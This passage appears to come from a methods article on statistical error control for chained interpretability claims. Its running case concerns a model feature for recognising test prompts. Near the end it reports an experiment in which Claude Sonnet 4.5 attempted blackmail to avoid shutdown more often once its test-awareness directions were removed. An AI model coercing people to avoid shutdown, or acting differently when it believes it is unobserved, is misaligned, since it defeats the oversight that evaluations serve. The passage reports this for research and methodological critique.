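2 × *D* × *q* × δ*,

where *D* is the depth of the tree and δ* is usually near 1 and never above 1.44. With three links and *q* = 0.05, the limit is about 30%. To bring it down to 5%, the team would need a *q* of about 0.008. Lynch and Guo (2016), in *On Procedures Controlling the FDR for Testing Hierarchically Ordered Hypotheses*, note that Yekutieli's proof also requires independent p-values, and they offer procedures that allow some kinds of dependence.

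*DAGGER* (Ramdas, Chen and colleagues, 2017) extends gatekeeping to graphs in which a hypothesis can depend on several earlier ones. This suits a claim like "the model can report the state that makes it cautious", which needs both the existence link and the causal link. The method tests all hypotheses at one depth together before moving to the next, and it never uses later p-values to decide earlier tests. A team can therefore skip the steering runs for features that fail the existence test.

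If the team is to reject *r* hypotheses at the current depth, the threshold for hypothesis *i* is

α × (ℓᵢ/*L*) × (*m*ᵢ + *r* + *R* − 1)/*m*ᵢ.

*L* is the number of end points in the graph, ℓᵢ is the number of those below hypothesis *i* (or 1 if *i* is an end point), *m*ᵢ is the number of hypotheses from *i* downward, and *R* is the number already rejected at earlier depths. As in Benjamini–Hochberg, the team uses the largest *r* for which at least *r* hypotheses pass. The table applies this rule to features A to D from the earlier example, with α = 0.05.

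| Link | Threshold | Features that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | 0.0208 | A, B, C |
| Cause | 0.0438 | A, B, C |
| Report | 0.1000 | A, B |

The team can make eight claims, compared with five under the familywise graph, but the threshold for the report link is twice alpha. The threshold can exceed alpha because true claims earlier in a chain lower the average share of false claims. For example, Lynch and Guo describe a fixed-sequence rule that tests the three links of a single chain at 0.05, 0.075 and 0.15. Suppose the first two links are real and certain to pass, and the report link is false. The team wrongly claims the report link 15% of the time. When it does, one of its three claims is false, so the average share of false claims is 0.15 × 1/3, or 5%.

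The same dilution happens with several features. If the first two links hold for A, B and C but the report link holds for none of them, the chance of at least one false report claim is about 24%, yet the false discovery rate is still below 5%. The false discovery rate is therefore a poor standard for a team whose main claim is that the model can report its state.

The thresholds in the table are valid if the p-values are independent or positively dependent. Ramdas and colleagues also give a version with lower thresholds that allows any kind of dependence. With the standard adjustment they suggest, the team could claim only that feature A exists. With the familywise graph, the team could make five claims from the same data, and the graph is valid under any dependence, so it is the safer choice for four features. Controlling the false discovery rate becomes more attractive as the number of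 chains grows. In simulations on a graph of 4,952 gene categories, methods that control it detected more real effects than the familywise methods when many of the nulls were true.

The guarantee also fails if the team later selects the most interesting claims from the list, because a 5% false discovery rate among 200 claims does not mean a 5% rate among the ten selected.

### Counting real features without naming them

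Goeman and Solari (2011), in *Multiple Testing for Exploratory Research*, argue that exploration should allow some false positives and let researchers follow up any set of hypotheses they like, even one chosen after seeing the data. Their method lets the researcher pick the set, a choice usually made by the testing procedure, and then gives a lower limit on how many real effects the set contains.

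The method uses closed testing, but it keeps the rejected joint hypotheses that other procedures discard. Suppose four independent features each have a p-value of 0.06. Bonferroni, Holm and Benjamini–Hochberg all reject nothing at 0.05. Fisher's combination test, however, adds up the evidence in a set of *k* features by calculating

−2 × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₖ).

If all *k* nulls are true, this sum follows a chi-square distribution with 2*k* degrees of freedom. Each p-value of 0.06 contributes 5.63.

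| Features in the set | Sum | Needed at 0.05 | All nulls in the set true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.63 | 5.99 | Not rejected |
| 2 | 11.25 | 9.49 | Rejected |
| 3 | 16.88 | 12.59 | Rejected |
| 4 | 22.51 | 15.51 | Rejected |

Closed testing rejects the hypothesis that both nulls in a pair are true only if the tests reject that pair and every larger set containing it. Here the tests reject all of these sets, so the team can reject that hypothesis for every pair of features. If two or more of the four nulls were true, at least one of these rejections would be wrong. The team can therefore claim with 95% confidence that at least three of the four features are real.

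From the count, a team knows that at least three of the four features are real, but not which ones. The team is like a doctor who orders 20 laboratory tests and learns only that some are abnormal. A critic quoted by Frane made that comparison about Bonferroni correction, but Frane answers that it describes a single overall test, not Bonferroni. The count is still useful for planning, since a team that follows up all four features can expect at least three to be worth the effort.

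All the limits hold at once, so the team can look at every possible set before choosing one. In an example from Goeman and Solari with 16 possible side effects of a drug, neither a familywise correction nor Benjamini–Hochberg found anything. Their method showed that at least one of three stomach and bowel problems was real, even though the researcher would have noticed what the three had in common only after seeing the results. *Dealing with multiple testing* recommends the approach for setting realistic expectations for further studies, not for final decisions.

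In *Discussion of "Multiple Testing for Exploratory Research"*, Heller (2011) connects the method to counting how many studies reproduced a finding. A team that tested the causal link in four models and got independent p-values of 0.06 in all four could claim the effect in at least three of them.

This freedom to choose hypotheses after seeing the data weakens the guarantee. In a data set of ten body measurements from 22 men, a selection algorithm chose four measurements as predictors of body mass. Goeman and Solari could guarantee that at least one of the four was relevant. If the researchers had named those four in advance, the guarantee would have been at least two. Fisher's test can also miss a single strong result. If one feature has a p-value of 0.012 and three others have 0.9, Holm's method detects the strong one, while closed testing with Fisher's test detects none.

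Assuming independence is a more serious problem for features inside one model. Suppose the four features were near-copies of one another and none was real. Their p-values would rise and fall together, and Fisher's test would wrongly reject the full set about 14% of the time instead of 5%. Testing each feature on its own random sample of prompts avoids this. If the features must share prompts, the team can replace Fisher's test with the Simes test, which allows some positive dependence. But with four p-values of 0.06, the Simes test rejects nothing, so the team can no longer claim three real features.

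The team must also list all candidates and fix the confidence level before seeing the results. Hartog and Lei prove that closed testing with e-values provides a form of error control even when researchers choose alpha after seeing the data, which closed testing with p-values generally does not.

### Which remedy fits which stage

The remedies suit different moments in a project because each gives up a different part of the familywise guarantee.

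| Stage | Remedy | What the team gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for a phenomenon, with no fixed list of tests | Free exploration, with a record of what the team tried | Any stated error rate |
| Deciding which of several listed candidates to follow up | Goeman and Solari's counts | Knowing which candidates are real |
| Mapping many chains at once | False discovery rate control on a graph | Confidence in any single claim, in the last links, or in a hand-picked part of the list |
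| Establishing the main claim | One promotion to a gated test on new data | A second chance, and control over the whole research program |

A team can use exploration data for both the count and the graph if it listed the hypotheses before looking at those data, but promotion always requires new data. A project does not have to go through every stage. A team with one well-understood feature can go straight from a pilot to the gated test, and a team that only wants a catalog of features may never need to promote anything.

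## Reporting the result and judging a published chain

Ordered gates also limit what a team may write about its results. The team should draft a sentence for every possible outcome before it sees the data, because it is easy to describe a failed gate as a near miss afterward.

### What the team may say after each outcome

The table covers the running case with the fixed order existence, cause, report.

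| Outcome | What the team may claim | What it should write about the other links |
|---|---|---|
| All gates pass | In this model, the feature carries information about whether a prompt is a test. Raising it increases refusals by more than 5 points and "yes" answers to "Is this a test?" by more than 10 points. | Nothing further |
| The report gate fails | The feature carries this information, and raising it increases refusals by more than 5 points. | "We did not establish that the model's answers depend on the feature." |
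| The causal gate fails | The feature carries this information. | "We did not establish that the feature increases refusals. We did not test the report link because the causal gate failed." |
| The existence gate fails | Nothing about a "this is a test" feature | "We did not establish that this direction represents 'this is a test'. We did not test the causal and report links because the existence gate failed." |

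If the plan puts the causal and report links on parallel branches, the team can still test the report link at its reserved alpha after the causal gate fails. Even with the result in the first row, the team cannot claim that "the model knows it is being tested" or "the feature explains why the model is cautious on real tests". Those claims need the separate tests described earlier.

Often the team will already have measured a link that the design no longer allows it to test. It can report the measurement like this: "Raising direction 14 increased refusals by 12 percentage points (90% interval 8 to 16). We did not formally test this effect because the existence gate failed, so the study's 5% error limit does not cover it." The example uses a number for the direction because the label failed its test, and it includes an interval but no p-value, as the SELECT investigators did for their untested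 endpoints. If the team mentions the effect in the abstract, it should also mention the failed gate. If it never measured a blocked link, it should say so.

### Conclusions written before the data

In *Located but Not Releasable*, Xun (2026) studied a small transformer, with 25.7 million parameters, that answers questions about cause and effect. Xun had previously found that the model's activations contain the correct causal structure even when its answers follow a misleading correlation. The new study tested whether an intervention could make the model use that structure. Before each experiment, Xun archived the thresholds, the conclusion for each possible outcome and the next step after a failure, along with a digital fingerprint of each file that would reveal later changes.

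The first three gates all failed.

| Question | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Is the decoded information tied to behavior? | Measurable in at least 25 of 50 scenarios | 11 |
| Do the representations match across two kinds of evidence? | Similarity of at least 0.7 | 0.061–0.068 |
| Does the signal carry over to new kinds of scenario? | AUROC above a fixed floor | 0.366 at worst, below chance |

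Following the plan, Xun then copied activations from matching runs in which the model did use the causal structure. This test passed, restoring on average 89% of the intended change in behavior at the best site. But a version that triggered the intervention automatically failed three of its five criteria. The prewritten conclusion was that the structure's location was established but "behavior-level release is not achieved at this resolution with this method". A further version without the automatic trigger also failed, and a rule fixed in advance then barred the next planned experiment.

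The archived wording prevented Xun from presenting the partial success as a working method, but it did not prevent a misreading. Xun first recorded that the intervention had disturbed the model without helping it. The detailed logs then showed that the trigger had not fired in any of the 2,400 responses that needed it, so the intervention had never run. A team should therefore log whether each intervention ran, as well as whether the gate passed.

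A conclusion can also be too strong when the researcher writes it. After the last failure, the conclusion in Xun's template was that "the linear release family, fixed and adaptive alike, is bounded as a whole". The experiment had tested only a fixed direction and one calculated separately for each prompt. With the second, the error that the experiment was meant to remove fell from 0.382 to 0.311 at half strength and 0.264 at full strength, against a target of 0.08. The error was still falling at the highest strength tested, and other directions might have worked better. The data support the narrower conclusion that these directions did not reach the target at the strengths tested.

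### Thresholds that a team cannot quietly weaken

McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, set four numerical bars for judging whether a written specification explains a small transformer. The specification had to match the model's outputs and weights, and predict the effects of patching and ablating the model's components. The patching and ablation predictions each had to correlate above 0.99 with the measured effects. McCann argues that a claim that misses such a bar "cannot be silently re-scoped to a weaker form".

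The study shows why a team has to choose the measurement method in advance, along with the threshold. The original method for predicting patching effects gave correlations from −0.632 to 0.585 in five models, far below the threshold. McCann replaced it with a method whose predictions equal the measured effects by mathematical identity, apart from rounding, and the correlations rose above 0.9995. The new method is more accurate, but a wrong specification would also pass the threshold under it.

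McCann acknowledges this and adds that the claim about weights passes its bar automatically, because the specification came from the model's own weights. Within a single model, only the test for outputs was substantive, and its result missed the threshold by a factor of 1.74. When McCann used one model's specification to predict effects in other trained models, the correlations were only 0.52–0.69. Before fixing a bar, a team should check that a false claim could fail it.

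### Verdict levels and audits

*Verdicts*, part of an online framework for judging claims about mechanisms, grades the evidence in five levels.

| Verdict | Main evidence required |
|---|---|
| Proposed | A precise, falsifiable claim and at least one measurement |
| Causally suggestive | Disrupting the mechanism changes the behavior more than disrupting random parts of the same size |
| Mechanistically supported | The mechanism can produce the behavior with little help from the rest of the model, and disrupting it affects other behaviors much less |
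| Triangulated | Methods with different assumptions agree, and the result holds for new prompts or model sizes |
| Validated (within scope) | A complete account of every component, with a new numerical prediction that researchers later confirmed |

A claim must meet every requirement of a level to reach it, so its weakest kind of evidence limits its verdict. Two further verdicts are outside this scale. "Underdetermined" means the evidence fits several explanations about equally well, and "disconfirmed" means there is evidence against the claim. A failed gate alone would not justify "disconfirmed".

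The levels and the gates measure different things. If all three gates in the running case pass, the claim that the feature makes the model cautious still ranks only as "proposed", because the team raised the feature and never removed it. The claim would need to pass the ablation test described earlier to reach the next level. The levels don't account for how many features a team tried before finding one that qualified. A published claim therefore needs both a verdict and an account of the testing plan.

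*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers should track which evidence and earlier claims each new claim depends on. It also proposes a shared platform for replications, criticisms and negative results, and guidelines that the community can revise. Its motivating example is a pair of peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about one mechanism. A third study found that both were partly right but could not be compared because their methods differed.

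A gated plan records some of these dependencies. If later work overturns the existence link in the running case, readers can see that the labeled causal and report claims are no longer supported either. Lan and colleagues warn that passing a checklist can give a false sense of rigor. The bars that were passed automatically in McCann's study are an example.

None of these proposals sets a familywise error rate for a whole chain, and no published study appears to have controlled one across the stages from existence through cause to report. Xun's study has the right structure, but its Bonferroni correction covers only two comparisons in the localization stage. McCann compares each result with a fixed number and sets no overall error rate. The method is not established practice, though a study could have used it under another name.

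### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) make an unusually long chain of claims in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a paper Anthropic published in July 2026. They argue that Claude models have a small set of internal representations that the models can report and reason with, while most of their processing happens elsewhere. The term "global workspace" comes from a neuroscience theory in which information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialized systems at once. The researchers take no position on whether models have subjective experience.

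Their main tool, the Jacobian lens, looks for directions that would make the model more likely to say a given word, now or later. Let *h*(*t*) be the activation at the layer under study for token *t*, and *z*(*t′*) the activation at or near the last layer for the same or a later token *t′*. The researchers calculate how a tiny change in the first alters the second, and average the result over token positions and 1,000 text samples:

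*J* = E[∂*z*(*t′*) / ∂*h*(*t*)], with *t′* ≥ *t*.

*J* is a matrix, and each layer has its own. Averaging matters because an activation may promote a word in one context for reasons specific to that context. To read an activation, the researchers apply the matrix and then the model's usual final step:

lens(*h*) = softmax(*W* × norm(*Jh*)),

where *W* converts final activations into a score for each token in the vocabulary. The result is a ranked list of tokens that the activation tends to make the model say. Each token also has its own direction in the layer, which researchers can use for steering or ablation.

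Most experiments swap two concepts. Suppose the "soccer" and "rugby" directions are perpendicular and have strengths of 6 and 1. The researchers set the strengths to 1 and 6 and leave the rest of the activation unchanged.

The J-space is the set of activations that can be made by combining a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. It accounts for less than 10% of the variance in the model's activations.

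### Five claims and their evidence

Most of the results come from Claude Sonnet 4.5, with key checks on Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

| Claim about the J-space | Experiment | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report: the model can say what is in it | Ask the model to think of an item, such as a sport, then swap in another item | The same swap using the part of each concept outside the J-space | New item among the top five outputs in 59% of trials, against 5% |
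| Modulation: instructions change its contents | Tell the model to think about a concept while copying an unrelated sentence | No instruction, or an instruction to ignore the concept | Concept almost never present without an instruction, often present with one, less often under "ignore" |
| Internal reasoning: it holds unspoken steps | Swap the middle step of a two-step question | The same swap outside the J-space | Matching answer in 61% of 90 prompts, against 28% |
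| Generalization: many operations can use one representation | Apply the same swap, such as France to China, to questions about capitals, languages and continents | The same swap at double strength | 76 of 192 swaps succeed, or 101 at double strength |
| Selectivity: flexible tasks need it and automatic ones do not | Swap the language of a passage, such as Spanish to French | The same swap while the model continues the passage or looks for a change of language | In eight passages, nearly all answers about the language change, and the other two tasks are largely unaffected |

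The evidence for internal reasoning is the most convincing. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to identify a spider without naming it. Swapping the "spider" direction for the "ant" direction changed the answer from 8 to 6. When the researchers swapped only the part of a concept outside the J-space and stopped that change from re-entering the J-space in later layers, the success rate fell from 28% to 6%. Swapping the middle step took effect about 17% of the model's depth earlier than swapping the answer, which makes it unlikely that the "spider" direction works only because it contains some of the answer.

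The gap between 59% and 5% in the report result is less surprising than it looks. The lens selects directions for their effect on the model's words, so they should change what the model says more than other directions do. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they expected this by construction. A stronger test used concept injection, adding a concept's direction while the model read the question. This made the model name that concept in most trials, but only when it reached the point of reporting an injected thought.

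The baseline for modulation is weak because its prompt gives no instruction and never mentions the concept. The word alone could therefore explain why the concept appears under the instructed prompts. Gurnee and colleagues found that just mentioning a concept could activate it almost as strongly as telling the model to focus on it. The lower rate under "ignore" is better evidence that the model has control, but it depended on the wording. With different prompts, the concept appeared in nearly every trial, even when the researchers told the model not to think about it.

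The 192 trials reuse 16 concepts in 16 question types, so they provide less evidence for generalization than 192 independent trials would. Swaps succeeded most often for countries and rarely for number words. Gurnee and colleagues found that swaps tended to fail when the original concept was only weakly active. This is a useful lead, but they identified the pattern after seeing the failures.

Selectivity depends on deciding which tasks are automatic. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that automatic processing in a language model could be defined as processing that does not need the J-space. Under that definition, the claim that automatic tasks do not need the J-space could never fail. They also list one-step factual recall as automatic, yet removing the most active J-space directions greatly reduced scores on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. Some of those questions may take more than one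 step, but researchers have to decide that before seeing the scores. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot predict whether an arbitrary task will need the J-space.

### Which order of hypotheses fits the paper

The researchers first searched for representations that the model could report, and were surprised to find that these had the other four properties. Jack Lindsey, one of the paper's authors, gave the same account to two neuroscientists whom Anthropic had invited to comment, according to *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026).

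The report test belongs first here, unlike in the running case, because reportability defines the representations that the other claims are about. The "caution" feature named for its effect on refusals was a similar case. The researchers also discovered reportability first, but that is a coincidence.

The other four claims should branch in parallel after the report gate, because none requires another to be true. For example, a model could use a reportable representation in reasoning without being able to activate it when instructed.

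The paper's main conclusion has a different structure because Gurnee and colleagues call a set of representations workspace-like only if it has all five properties. A team making only that claim could use the intersection–union test.

### Which results count as discovery

The lens, the J-space and the range of layers that the authors call the workspace all came from exploration. The authors describe their choice of where the workspace ends as "somewhat post-hoc", and they used different numbers of directions in different experiments. The five functional results are also exploratory. Some of their differences, such as 61% against 28% on 90 prompts, are far too large to be due to chance. The remaining uncertainty concerns which prompts, layers and comparisons the authors chose, and a p-value from the same data cannot remove it.

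A few results come closer to confirmation because someone stated a prediction first. In their first draft, Dehaene and Naccache noted that the paper had not shown "ignition", the sudden all-or-nothing entry of information into the human workspace. They suggested giving the model inputs of graded strength. A later version of the paper included a related experiment that mixed the embeddings of two country names in different proportions. Activations in the early layers followed the mixture gradually, while those from about a third of the way through the model switched abruptly to one country or the other. The result agrees with an outside prediction, although the researchers still chose the measurement after exploring the same model.

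The experiment closest to the running case is exploratory. In a test scenario where Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional". The researchers removed the directions for these and related words. The model then called the scenario a test in 3% of responses, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180, up from 0. If the 180 responses in each condition were independent, the one-sided p-value would be about 0.0001.

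But the responses came from only six prompts, and the researchers had chosen the words from lens readouts on those same prompts. With prompts as the units, a simple sign test could not give a p-value below 1/64, or 0.016, even if blackmail increased on all six. Nanda adds in a commentary that removing the directions may mainly stop the model from writing words like "fake", which would itself change the rest of its reasoning. The experiment is a good reason to test the link between test awareness and behavior on new scenarios, with equally strong ablations of unrelated words as a control.

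### What the commentators accepted and what replicated

Anthropic chose the commentators, and Dehaene and Naccache helped develop the workspace theory that inspired the paper. The commentaries are still useful because the commentators disagree about how much the evidence shows.

Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study AI consciousness, separate three claims that the paper's title could suggest. They find strong evidence for the weakest, that some representations are available for report and reasoning. A stronger claim is that these representations form one connected system, with shared mechanisms controlling what enters it and what it affects. The strongest is that this system matches the workspace of the neuroscience theory, which links many specialized modules. They consider the evidence for the two stronger claims incomplete. The lens selects directions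 for their influence, so those directions could work in unrelated ways. Gurnee and colleagues also say they do not know what causes a representation to enter the J-space and have not found clearly separate modules.

Nanda accepts that models store intermediate steps in a space that the lens partly captures, but warns that it is easy to read too much into a theory fitted to results afterward. Nanda and two colleagues repeated some of the work on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B.

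| Experiment on Qwen | Result |
|---|---|
| Report | Weak but positive effect |
| Modulation | Moderate success |
| Multilingual prompts and typing errors | Replicated |
| Word associations | Low scores, which Nanda still counts as a success |
| Two-step factual questions | Swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the middle step |
| Poetry and arithmetic | Did not replicate |

Nanda describes the core claims as replicated, but the table supports some much better than others. The results on two-step questions, poetry and arithmetic did not clearly replicate in Qwen, though they were among those Nanda found most persuasive in Claude. Nanda suggests that the factual questions were too easy and that the other failures may reflect mistakes in the experiment or a weaker model. Both explanations are reasonable, so the failures leave these links unproved in Qwen but do not disprove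 them. The score for word associations may be low because each question accepted only one answer, but a threshold fixed in advance would have settled whether it counted as a success.

Gurnee and colleagues were looking for a new phenomenon and did not break a confirmatory plan, so the original paper is not a failed trial. As exploration, it is very productive, because it offers a method that needs few resources, along with several specific predictions that other teams can test. Its title is too broad, since most of the evidence comes from one company's models. In the terms of *Verdicts*, the claim about internal reasoning is probably "causally suggestive". Removing J-space directions damages two-step reasoning, but swapping a step does not show that the J-space could produce the reasoning with little help from the rest of the model.

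### What a confirmatory replication would test

A team running a confirmatory study would fix the lens, the layers, the number of directions and the scoring before running any test. It could then test hypotheses like these, where the thresholds are illustrative.

| Claim | Null hypothesis | Weakness it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Report | Injecting a J-space direction makes the model name the concept at most 20 points more often than injecting a direction that promotes the word equally strongly but comes from another method | The lens selects directions that affect words |
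| Modulation | "Think about X" puts X in the readout at most 10 points more often than a sentence that only mentions X | A mention alone can activate a concept |
| Internal reasoning | In early workspace layers, swapping the middle step gives the matching answer at most 10 points more often than swapping the answer itself | The swap may change the answer directly |
| Generalization | The swap succeeds in at most half of new question types, using concepts above a fixed level of activity | Researchers explained the failures afterward |
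| Selectivity | The swap changes flexible tasks at most 30 points more often than automatic ones, as classified by people who have not seen any lens results | The definition of "automatic" may depend on the result |

The team would first test the report claim at 0.05. If it passed, the team could apply Holm's procedure to the other four claims, with thresholds starting at 0.0125. If the team wanted to make only the complete workspace claim, it could run all five tests at 0.05, but it would need about 96% power on each test to have an 80% chance of passing them all, assuming the tests were independent.

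The lens takes little data or compute to build. Gurnee and colleagues found that ten text samples worked almost as well as 1,000, and Nanda's team computed a lens for a 397-billion-parameter model in about an hour on eight GPUs. Gurnee and colleagues released their code and prompts. A confirmatory team can use the code but should write new prompts and choose new concepts.
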